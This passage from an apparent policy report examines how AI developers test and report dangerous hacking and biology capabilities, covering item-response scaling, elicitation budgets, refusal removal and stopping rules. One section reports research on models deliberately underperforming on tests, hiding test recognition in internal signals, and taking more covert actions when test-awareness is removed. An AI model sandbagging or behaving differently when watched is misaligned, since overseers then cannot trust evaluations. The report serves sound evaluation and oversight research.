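Reuel and colleagues, whose monitor tracks published AI test results in general, found even thinner documentation. Records for a typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields in the monitor's schema filled in. Every record of a test where the model works as an agent lacked both the plan for the test and the limits on the agent's work, which someone would need to repeat the test. The problem seemed worst when developers reported on themselves. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside group had reported a result, the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

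That zero probably exaggerates the difference, because the monitor collects data automatically and can miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a long report. The zero is better evidence that results are hard to find in a usable form than that developers never disclosed the details.

It also shows that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the monitor's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be chance, since the monitor ignores sampling error and a 100-question test can easily be off by more than 5%. Others may come from different settings, but readers often can't tell because the reports don't give them.

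### Why do developers leave so much out?

Some details could help an attacker, which Reed and colleagues suggest is one reason none of the 2025 reports included sample questions or full elicitation methods. OpenAI also had good reason not to name the browser that Astra broke into, because the browser's makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. But security can't explain why Google DeepMind left out human scores that were already public. Nor does it justify omitting all sample questions, since OpenAI had published redacted ones in 2024.

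Commercial secrecy explains other gaps. Methods that bring out a model's full ability may also improve the product, so a company has reason to keep them from competitors. It has much less to lose by publishing the number of experts in a baseline or the score that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues recommend attestation for methods too sensitive to publish.

Time pressure probably contributes too. Developers sometimes test new models under tight deadlines, which could help explain why the o3 report documented one biology test much better than another. Even the Astra report needed a correction 19 days after publication, when OpenAI found that it had set up a test of health advice incorrectly. But some of the missing items would take only a sentence to report, and before testing begins, a company can write down what would change its mind.

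The lack of a shared norm explains more of the pattern than any of these. If security or secrecy were the main cause, companies would tend to omit the same things, but in many cases one published what another omitted. Company safety policies vary in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. These scores also depend on judgment and apply to policies, not model reports. Still, they suggest that much of what is missing is feasible, because some competitor already does it.

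A norm might not be enough for companies that disclose almost nothing. By late 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba could have copied their competitors' reporting but had not. A company that publishes no biology results avoids both the work and the awkward questions a detailed report would raise. A checklist can help developers that want to report well, but others may need a legal requirement or customers who insist on seeing the results.

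## Can results be compared when developers use different tasks?

A common reporting format works well for comparing how rigorously developers tested their models, fairly well for comparing their conclusions, and badly for comparing their scores. Suppose Fernhill publishes the full details behind its 41 of 100 code excerpts, and its competitor does the same for the three simulated hospital networks, out of ten, that its model broke into. A hospital's security chief might want to compare the scores to learn which model is better at hacking. A regulator would care more about comparing the conclusions on whether either model could help the gang. An auditor might want to compare rigor to find out which company tested its model harder.

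### One test, several measurements

Scores can be hard to compare even when two developers use a test with the same name. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to troubleshoot problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version for its o3 report in which the model had to pick the single correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder form, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier form may have been saturated at 59%.

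A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have seen no progress in virology between the two models. If one company had reported o1 on the easier form while another reported o3 on the harder one, the weaker model would have scored 15 points higher.

Developers also use other forms of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the rest. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra puts the total at 322 questions, so developers don't agree on the test's size.

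Government testers face a smaller version of the same problem. CAISI, the US testing center at NIST, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model scored 21.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2. Extra runs or a small change in the setup could account for the difference.

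Full reporting would help readers avoid the worst comparisons, because STREAM requires developers to disclose changes to a public test. But it wouldn't let them convert a score on one version of the test into a score on the other.

### How two tests can share a scale

Examiners who set a new paper every year have the same problem, and they often solve it with item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the task. The simplest member, the Rasch model, is

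$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta-\delta$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task, *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below.

Suppose one AI model scores 60% on tasks of difficulty 0. Its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so its ability is 0 + 0.41 = 0.41. Another model scores 40% on tasks of difficulty 1. Its log-odds are −0.41, so its ability is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. The second model is more able despite its lower score. If the two swapped tests, the equation predicts that the first would score 36% on the harder tasks and the second would score 64% on the easier ones.

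All of this depends on knowing that the second test is one unit harder, which we can't learn from the two scores because the equation contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. If the second test had a difficulty of 0.5 and the second model an ability of 0.09, that model would still score 40%, but it would be the weaker of the two. When the tests have nothing in common, both accounts fit the data perfectly.

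Giving both tests to a third model can show how much their difficulty differs. Say it scores 50% on the first test and 27% on the second. Its ability is the same each time, so the drop in its log-odds from 0 to −0.99 must come from the tasks, and the second test is about one log-odds unit harder. Alternatively, if both of the original models attempt the same tasks, the difference between their log-odds on those tasks is the difference in their ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses AI models as the common test-takers. This is more practical than using people, because few people could sit every version of an exam.

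Fernhill and its competitor could try this with a model that anyone can download. Suppose this shared model solves 25 of Fernhill's 100 excerpts and breaks into one of the competitor's ten networks. If the tasks within each test are about equally hard, Fernhill's model is 0.73 units above the shared model and the competitor's is 1.35 units above it. The competitor's model therefore appears to be better at hacking by 0.62 units. But ten networks are so few that the 95% range for this gap runs from about −1.9 to +3.2, so either model could be ahead. The calculation also assumes that finding flaws in short excerpts and breaking into networks are the same ability.

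### The scales that already exist

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked published scores in a similar way. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. It fitted this equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, and *σ* converts log-odds back into a percentage. The slope *α* lets scores rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. The team had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such a model does little to link the benchmarks.

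On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the scale explains an average of 71% of the variation in results. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. A single number doesn't show this kind of specialization. That is a serious drawback for judging danger, because a model could be average overall and excellent at virology.

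Government institutes now also use such scales. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) applied the Rasch model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, then rescaled the results so that a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, each plus or minus about 28 points.

CAISI's evaluation also shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Even if DeepSeek had reported every score accurately and in full, readers who relied on its selection would have underestimated how far the model trailed American ones by six months.

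CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall but to Opus 4.6, a later model, at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on its own hacking tasks. It too found that GLM-5.2 performed much like Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks.

The two institutes used different test suites and still reached the same answer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to let developers choose their own tasks. Readers can see the agreement because both institutes had tested Opus 4.6. However, the agreement did not extend to a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5, although the British institute treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

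UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, because of the way it was hosted. They placed it on the hacking scale using ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, so its score has a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores. All 41 tasks concern flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at that kind of work, its position on the scale will be wrong in a way that the interval doesn't reflect.

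### How far off can a link be?

The Rasch model assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all of them. The error may not affect rankings much. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found that a more flexible equation fitted results on the programming test SWE-bench Verified better, but its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995 with those from the Rasch model.

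A shortage of models is a bigger problem. Exam boards have thousands of test-takers, while CAISI had 35 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the methods that scale to large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few of them or their abilities are unevenly spread.

Revising a test can also stretch its scale. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Seven models had results on both the original version of this measure and its successor. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimates that when one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6. Converting old results by adding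 a constant on METR's logarithmic scale would therefore understate the gaps between strong and weak models. Costa calculates that evaluators would need results from roughly 23 to 31 models on both versions to reliably detect a distortion of 10%. Only a few companies build the leading models, so most of the models tested on both versions would have to be older or smaller ones.

The biggest difficulty for a procedural standard is separating a model's ability from how well it was elicited. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut found that 93 of the 111 models in the public SWE-bench Verified results appeared in only one scaffold. For those models, nobody can tell whether a high score came from a good model or a good scaffold.

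For the few models and scaffolds that people had tested in several combinations, Bulut attributes 81% of the differences in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. These estimates are imprecise, and even a factor with a small share can make a comparison misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold. GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold but 38% to 39% in two others. Under a procedural standard, each developer would normally test its own model in its own scaffold, so outsiders could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

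Linking also makes sense only if both tests measure the same ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends checking this first by comparing how models rank on each. Abilities estimated from the easy and hard versions of a science test correlated at 0.99. The correlation was only 0.80 for the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same mathematics competition, probably because the experiment was small. A test that uses code excerpts and one that uses hospital networks have much less in common than two editions of one competition.

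### Human performance as a yardstick

Developers that share neither tasks nor models can compare their models' results with people's. Fernhill's twelve professional testers averaged 50 on the excerpts, which puts its model 0.36 units below them. If the same professionals also attacked the competitor's ten networks, their scores would in principle link the two tests, as a shared model's would.

In practice, each company recruits its own people. Suppose the competitor hired computer science students, who broke into two of the ten networks. The competitor would report that its model performs above human level and Fernhill would report the opposite, even if the two models were equally capable. Even if both companies gave people the same tools and time as the model, as Costa argues they should, readers of their full reports would learn only that one company tested students and the other professionals,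 not how much better the professionals are.

A human baseline also applies only to the form of the test that people took. On the virology test, people took the harder form, so models that took the easier one look too strong by comparison.

Human uplift studies have a more natural unit, the improvement in people's success, but their results also depend on which participants and comparison group each company chooses. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, which could lead companies to make more similar choices.

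Developers could also express difficulty as the time or experience a person would need. The British institute sorts its short tasks into four levels of experience, from technical non-experts to people with more than ten years in cybersecurity. It estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for its 32-step attack on a company network. If Fernhill reported that its excerpts take a professional ten minutes each, readers could see that the 32-step attack requires far more sustained work.

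Some evidence suggests that time horizons reflect more than the particular tasks used to measure them. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explained 85% of the variation in models' time horizons, which METR measures on separate tasks. By their conversion, the capability gap between o3 and GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about 1.7 times as long.

But the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. In minutes, a model can read code that would take a person a week, and it may fail at a judgment that takes an expert seconds. Many of the figures are also estimates, because paying experts to spend 20 hours on each task is expensive.

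Requiring a model to succeed half the time can also mislead. Kimi K3 completed the 20-hour network attack in one of ten attempts, while two stronger models completed it in six and seven. By the usual criterion, Kimi K3 can't do the task, but a gang that can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts in a real hospital might alert someone.

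### Do both models cross the same line?

A regulator can compare developers' conclusions without converting one company's scores into another's, as long as each developer works out where the danger threshold falls on its own test. For Fernhill's gang, the threshold might be 50 of 100 excerpts. The competitor might decide that breaking into even one realistic network meets its threshold. A reader could then see that Fernhill cannot rule the capability out and that the competitor's model has it.

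The results can be compared only if both companies are asking about the same threshold, and each company defines its own thresholds in its safety framework. If Fernhill has a funded gang in mind and its competitor has a teenager in mind, two reports that the threshold was not reached would not mean the same thing.

Common reporting makes such mismatches visible, since both companies must describe the attacker and explain the threshold, but it can't remove them. In biology the problem has shrunk without any rule requiring it, because OpenAI and Anthropic now use similar lower and upper levels. Their conclusions are therefore easier to compare than their scores, although each company still uses its own judgment to decide which test results correspond to each level.

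The strength of the evidence may also differ. Two companies could both report that a model is below the threshold even if only one used a test that can rule the skill out.

### Who tested harder?

Rigor is the easiest of the three to compare, because staff hours, attempts and computing budgets have the same units whatever the task. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Each run of the network attack could use up to 100 million tokens. The institute says it made no special effort to draw out the downloadable models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. An auditor could compare this with Fernhill's account of its prompt tuning and judge which test came closer to what a determined attacker would do.

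Even token budgets need defined units. CAISI limits models to one million "weighted" tokens on its set of hacking puzzles, counting the model's output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A reader who compared that budget directly with the British one would get the ratio wrong. A reporting standard could fix this by requiring developers to give the unweighted token count as well.

| Comparison | What a reader needs | What common reporting provides |
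|---|---|---|
| Scores | Enough tasks or models in common | Warnings about differences, but no conversion |
| Conclusions | The same threat threshold, located on each test | Each developer's threshold and its reasons |
| Rigor | Effort in the same units | Most of what is needed, if the units are defined |

### Free tests with a few shared tasks

A hybrid design could make scores more comparable. Developers would still design most of their tests, but each would also run a small common set of anchor tasks. For hacking, a public institute might maintain 100 tasks that range from easy to too hard for any current model.

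Each developer would run the anchor tasks twice, once in a standard scaffold and once in its own best setup. The standard runs would compare models under equal conditions. The gap between a developer's two scores would show how much its elicitation adds, which the public SWE-bench results rarely show. Developers could then use the anchor results to place their own tasks on the common scale, and a regulator could set a threshold on that scale.

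*DualEval* (2026) offers some evidence that anchors help. It combines fixed-answer questions, which serve as anchors, with open-ended prompts scored by an automatic grader. In the one category without fixed-answer questions, ability estimates based on two different graders correlated at only 0.25. That category consisted of general prompts, which may be harder to grade anyway, so the lack of anchors might not explain all of the disagreement.

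The number of tasks required depends on what the regulator wants to know. Bulut found that ability estimates from 25 well-chosen tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with those from all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. But the systems tested scored from under 1% to 79%, and such different systems are easy to rank. Two leading models may be very close. With 25 tasks of suitable difficulty, a model that scores 50% is clearly distinguishable only from one that scores about 75% or more. With 100 tasks, that falls to about 64%. This is probably precise enough to show that a model is far from a threshold, but too coarse to rank close competitors.

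Anchor tasks are a small prescribed test, so they share the weaknesses of prescribed tests, including leakage and saturation. The institute would have to replace some of them regularly and keep the rest as a link to earlier years, and each replacement would add some error. A set calibrated on last year's models may also provide little information about a much stronger model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deals with this by generating new tasks near the limit of the tested model's ability and placing them on the existing scale.

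Linking works best with results for each question, which developers rarely publish. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a public repository for such data. Its records for one science test cover 198 questions and 69 models. For dangerous capabilities, developers would probably have to send these results to the institute in confidence.

In biology, where sharing tasks may be dangerous, developers could share reference models instead. Each developer would run the same few downloadable models on its private tests and publish their scores without revealing the questions. However, a reference model that scores zero on a test cannot link that test to others, because the log-odds of zero are undefined. Developers would also have to put as much effort into eliciting the reference models' capabilities as those of their own models, and they have little reason to do so.

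The leading companies have started to discuss a shared measure that needs no test tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But pretraining loss leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they break into a hospital's network.

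## What minimum quality of testing does it guarantee?

Even if a procedural standard can't make developers' scores comparable, it could still stop them from testing badly. The minimum quality it guarantees is that of the testing a developer would do if it wanted to spend as little as possible without breaking a rule.

### The worst assessment that complies

Suppose Fernhill has to follow only a disclosure standard, such as a version of STREAM for hacking. It tests its model on 20 code excerpts, with one attempt at each and all safety restrictions on. The model gets a plain prompt and no tools. It refuses 12 of the excerpts and gets three right. Fernhill explains that comparing the model with professional testers was too expensive, so it compares the score with its previous model's. It gives its staff one afternoon to interpret the results. Fernhill can still comply if it reports all this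 clearly.

An expert reader could see how weak the test was, but not what a better one would have found. Without refusals, the model's score could have been anywhere from 15%, if it could answer none of the 12 refused questions correctly, to 75%, if it could answer all of them. Better prompts or more attempts might raise the score further.

A conduct duty could require Fernhill to run the better test. Elicitation suits such a duty because a regulator can require it without choosing the tasks. An instruction to remove the model's refusals and allow several attempts makes sense whether the test uses code excerpts, simulated hospital networks or questions about viruses.

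### How much does effort change the score?

Testers can improve the prompts, give the model tools, allow more attempts or more computing time, train the model further, or remove its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods helped about as much as training with five to twenty times more compute. But the effect depends heavily on the method and the subject.

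Removing a model's refusals before testing can matter most. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, before releasing it. The team simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the public version scored zero because it always refused, so a company that tested only that version could have honestly reported zero. After the team trained the model to comply, taught it more biology and improved its use of a web browser, it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

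The training did not help with every skill. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

The same kind of effort barely improved the model's hacking scores. Removing refusals could not help, because the model never refused the hacking tests. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. It didn't use the web browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The team's other methods added at most four percentage points.

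Models released a few months later gained much more from extra computing time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models from November 2025 onward could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in other subjects by giving six models much more inference compute than testers normally allow.

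| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

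The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means one or two more problems solved. On HealthBench, using about 600 times as many tokens improved scores by almost nothing. On the institute's short hacking tasks, all ten models it tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A rule requiring ten million tokens for every test would therefore waste money on some tests and be too low for others.

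The token budget chosen for a test can change the conclusion about danger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a human about two hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to about 14 hours. That figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set is 12 hours, but even 12 hours would be six times as long.

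Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older models do. A developer that keeps last year's settings will therefore understate the new model's capabilities by more than it understated the old model's.

Extra attempts help too. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit another answer, scores rose by 6 to 17 points on the five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25 points if the testers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9 if they didn't. Whether that feedback is realistic depends on the threat. A hacker usually learns at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone growing a virus may have to wait days.

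Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws. On a live hospital network, so many failures would probably reveal the attacker.

### What do elicitation protocols ask for?

AISI wrote its protocol to make its own teams' experiments more consistent. Its testers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They report which methods failed and which worked. They also fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting method that might help. None of these steps depends on what the test is about, so a procedural standard could adopt them all.

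The institute accepts that elicitation is partly a craft and treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing. A regulator would find it hard to turn those parts into rules.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) also treats elicitation as a series of experiments. It calls tuning elicitation on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why, and what they did to try to get around them.

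Such records would show whether Fernhill's staff had tried two prompts or 40, but neither document sets a minimum. NAAIMES also leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing can count as good practice.

### Who decides whether Fernhill tried hard enough?

The EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, measures a developer's effort against the state of the art and the abilities of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios.

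Once a developer has described the attacker, officials can check fairly easily, without knowing much about code, whether the developer's testing effort was comparable to the attacker's. By AISI's figures, a hacking run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of Fernhill's 100 excerpts would cost around $5,000, which a gang hoping to collect a ransom from a hospital could afford. If Fernhill had allowed only a twentieth of those tokens, it would struggle to argue that it had matched the gang's effort.

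But Fernhill chooses the attacker. If its scenario involved a teenager with a free account, a plain prompt might be a fair match. The Code doesn't set a minimum attacker for elicitation, although its rules on protecting models from theft describe an attacking group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A regulator could make that group the default for hacking tests and ask developers to justify anything weaker.

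"State of the art" is harder to check, because even the leading developers' methods differ widely. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025, Anthropic reported results from five attempts at a virology test. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. All three companies could claim that their methods are state of the art, because there is no official number of attempts to compare them against.

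A developer could defend a limit of 2.5 million tokens by citing the British institute. The institute used that limit on short tasks when it compared downloadable models with the leading ones in 2026, even though it has shown that 2.5 million tokens can be far too few. The developer's defense would be weak because the institute was comparing models under equal conditions, not looking for the most each could do, but an official would still have to explain the difference.

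The developer makes the first judgment, and the AI Office can then review it. The Model Report must describe the elicitation and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. If the developer relies on a method as state of the art, it must also record why it chose that method and provide those reasons on request. The Code does not explicitly require a log of every prompt that staff tried and discarded, though such a log would be the best evidence of effort.

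Officials could most easily show a breach when there is no record at all. Five of the eight developers in the institute's comparison said nothing about elicitation in their public reports. That alone does not prove a breach, because signatories can put the details in their confidential reports. But if the confidential report also said nothing about elicitation, that would be a clear violation.

The AI Office could also repeat the test. If Fernhill had reported 27 correct answers out of 100 and an official got 41 after a few days' work on the prompts, Fernhill would have to explain the gap. It could reply that the official used methods nobody knew when it ran its test. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models long after their release. A fair retest would therefore use only methods that were public when the developer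 ran the original test.

Under a separate duty in the Code, developers must update their reports if new tools, further training or more computing time materially change what a model can do, or if better evaluation methods materially weaken the original case for its safety. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for future techniques and treating results as valid only for a limited time.

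Regulators could probably prove gross failures, such as testing a model with only a single plain prompt, but not small ones. For example, they would have a hard time using a competitor's 50 attempts to show that 12 were too few.

They could make the duty easier to enforce by publishing a list of what currently counts as state of the art. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes such a list for tests of whether people could lose control of a model. Evaluators would get the model's raw reasoning, permission to train it, versions with fewer safeguards and access to its internal signals. Apollo tests models for developers, so it would benefit from this access, but an official could still check whether evaluators had received each item.

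### When may a tester stop?

A standard could avoid fixing a number of tokens or attempts by telling developers to continue until the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of whether this has happened. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the full budget *B*, the remaining growth is

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

This is how many points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the score kept rising at the same rate. A gain of less than one point counts as weak growth.

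The limit is strict, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30 and the last doubling of the budget must therefore add less than 0.3 points. If Fernhill makes five attempts at each of 100 excerpts, it has 500 runs, and each success is worth 0.2 points. One more success after the last doubling gives a growth of 0.7, which passes, but two give 1.3, which fails. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a standard that used this measure would have to allow for it or require more runs.

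A level score doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, either. The model may have run into a time limit, or its software may handle long tasks badly. If a model refuses every question, its score also stays level at zero. Testers therefore need to remove refusals and fix the software before they apply the rule.

Some scores may keep rising up to the largest computing budget that testers can provide. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on two simulated attacks, one against a company network and one against an industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau.

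The security company Irregular has suggested using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money goes to hopeless attempts. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. That is the budget at which an attacker gets the best value, but the model may be able to do more with a larger one. Suppose that 100 runs cost $2 each with a small budget and 20 succeed, while with a large budget they cost $10 each and 28 succeed. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $36. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would miss eight successes, even though the extra $26 per success would not deter a ransomware gang.

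A better rule would require developers to keep increasing the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker could pay. They would publish the score at each budget and call any score still rising a lower bound, as AISI does. The rule would work for any task with an adjustable budget.

Testing could become expensive for long tasks. AISI found that a model uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a one-billion-token run would cost $1,200, and 500 runs would cost $600,000. A leading developer can afford that, but a small outside evaluator probably can't.

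More effort also reveals nothing once a test is too easy. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its short-task set, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Those results show that the models are very capable, but they don't establish the limits of their abilities.

### What if the model holds back?

All of these rules depend on the model trying to do well. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, and a larger budget would then only produce more bad answers.

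Testers aren't yet good at detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. After up to 160 hours of trying to identify those two, a second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three normal models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of two and a half that coin tosses would give.

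However, training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both models with hidden abilities. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't show that a model had been hiding anything. That ambiguity matters less in a dangerous capability assessment, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do. A standard could require developers to try this kind of training before they claim that a model lacks an ability.

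The method is not guaranteed to work on a model that holds back for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues studied models that people had trained to underperform, on tests with clear right answers. They warn that such models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that hold back on their own. Someone would also have to produce the correct example, even for a task at the limit of what anyone can do.

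A standard can also require developers to report signs that a model recognized a test, but the rate they report depends on whether they look at what the model wrote or at its internal signals. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found that the model wrote about being in a test in 0.8% of cases. In 6.5% of cases, its internal signals suggested that it recognized a test without saying so. A developer could truthfully report only the first figure and make test recognition look much rarer than the second suggests.

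A test can give a very different result when the model suspects it is being tested. In an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the share of cases in which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment measured misbehavior, not ability, so it doesn't show that models hide their skill at hacking or biology.

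NAAIMES points out that a model may recognize a test without saying so. A report that found no deliberate underperformance would therefore read the same whether the model had been honest or had fooled its testers. Most usefully, a standard can require testers to list the checks they made and state whether they could read the model's reasoning, examine its internal signals and train it. Readers could then judge how thorough the testers were.

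### A careful test of the wrong thing

Suppose Fernhill does everything right. It removes the refusals, trains the model on correct examples, spends more than the gang could and continues until the score levels off. The model still finds far fewer flaws than the professionals, and Fernhill concludes that the model wouldn't help the gang. The gang then uses it to write convincing emails to hospital staff, and a nurse gives away a password, so the gang doesn't need to find a flaw in the software.

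The Frontier Model Forum recognizes that developers often test for a bottleneck, a skill they think holds attackers back, and may choose the wrong one. It gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way nobody tested. Attackers may also combine two models that each have a skill the other lacks, while developers usually test one model at a time.

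Conduct duties can require Fernhill to explain why flaws in code matter and to consult people who know how gangs work. Those steps make Fernhill less likely to choose the wrong test, but an official who checks only whether it took them could still approve one.

If a regulator enforces them, duties on elicitation rule out:

- a reassuring score that comes from refusals
- a single plain prompt, or a budget far below what the stated attacker could afford
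- prompts that staff tuned on the same questions they used for the final score
- a score that was still rising when the developer presented it as the model's limit

They leave:

- a scenario in which the developer assumes too weak an attacker
- small shortfalls in effort, where nobody can say what counts as state of the art
- techniques that people discover after the model's release
- dangerous combinations of models that look harmless separately
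- a model that hides an ability well enough to fool its testers
- above all, a thorough test of a skill that the attacker doesn't need

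## How can a developer comply and still get the result it wants?

A developer that carefully tests a skill the attacker doesn't need may have made an honest mistake, or it may have picked that skill because it expected its model to do badly. Its report would look the same either way. A reassuring result can spare the company new safeguards, a delayed release or lost customers. Staff who hope for that result can get it without lying, because an assessment involves dozens of decisions with more than one defensible option, and they can keep choosing the option that makes a reassuring result more likely.

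A procedural standard may prevent such a choice, expose it to readers, or miss it.

### Picking an attacker who needs no help

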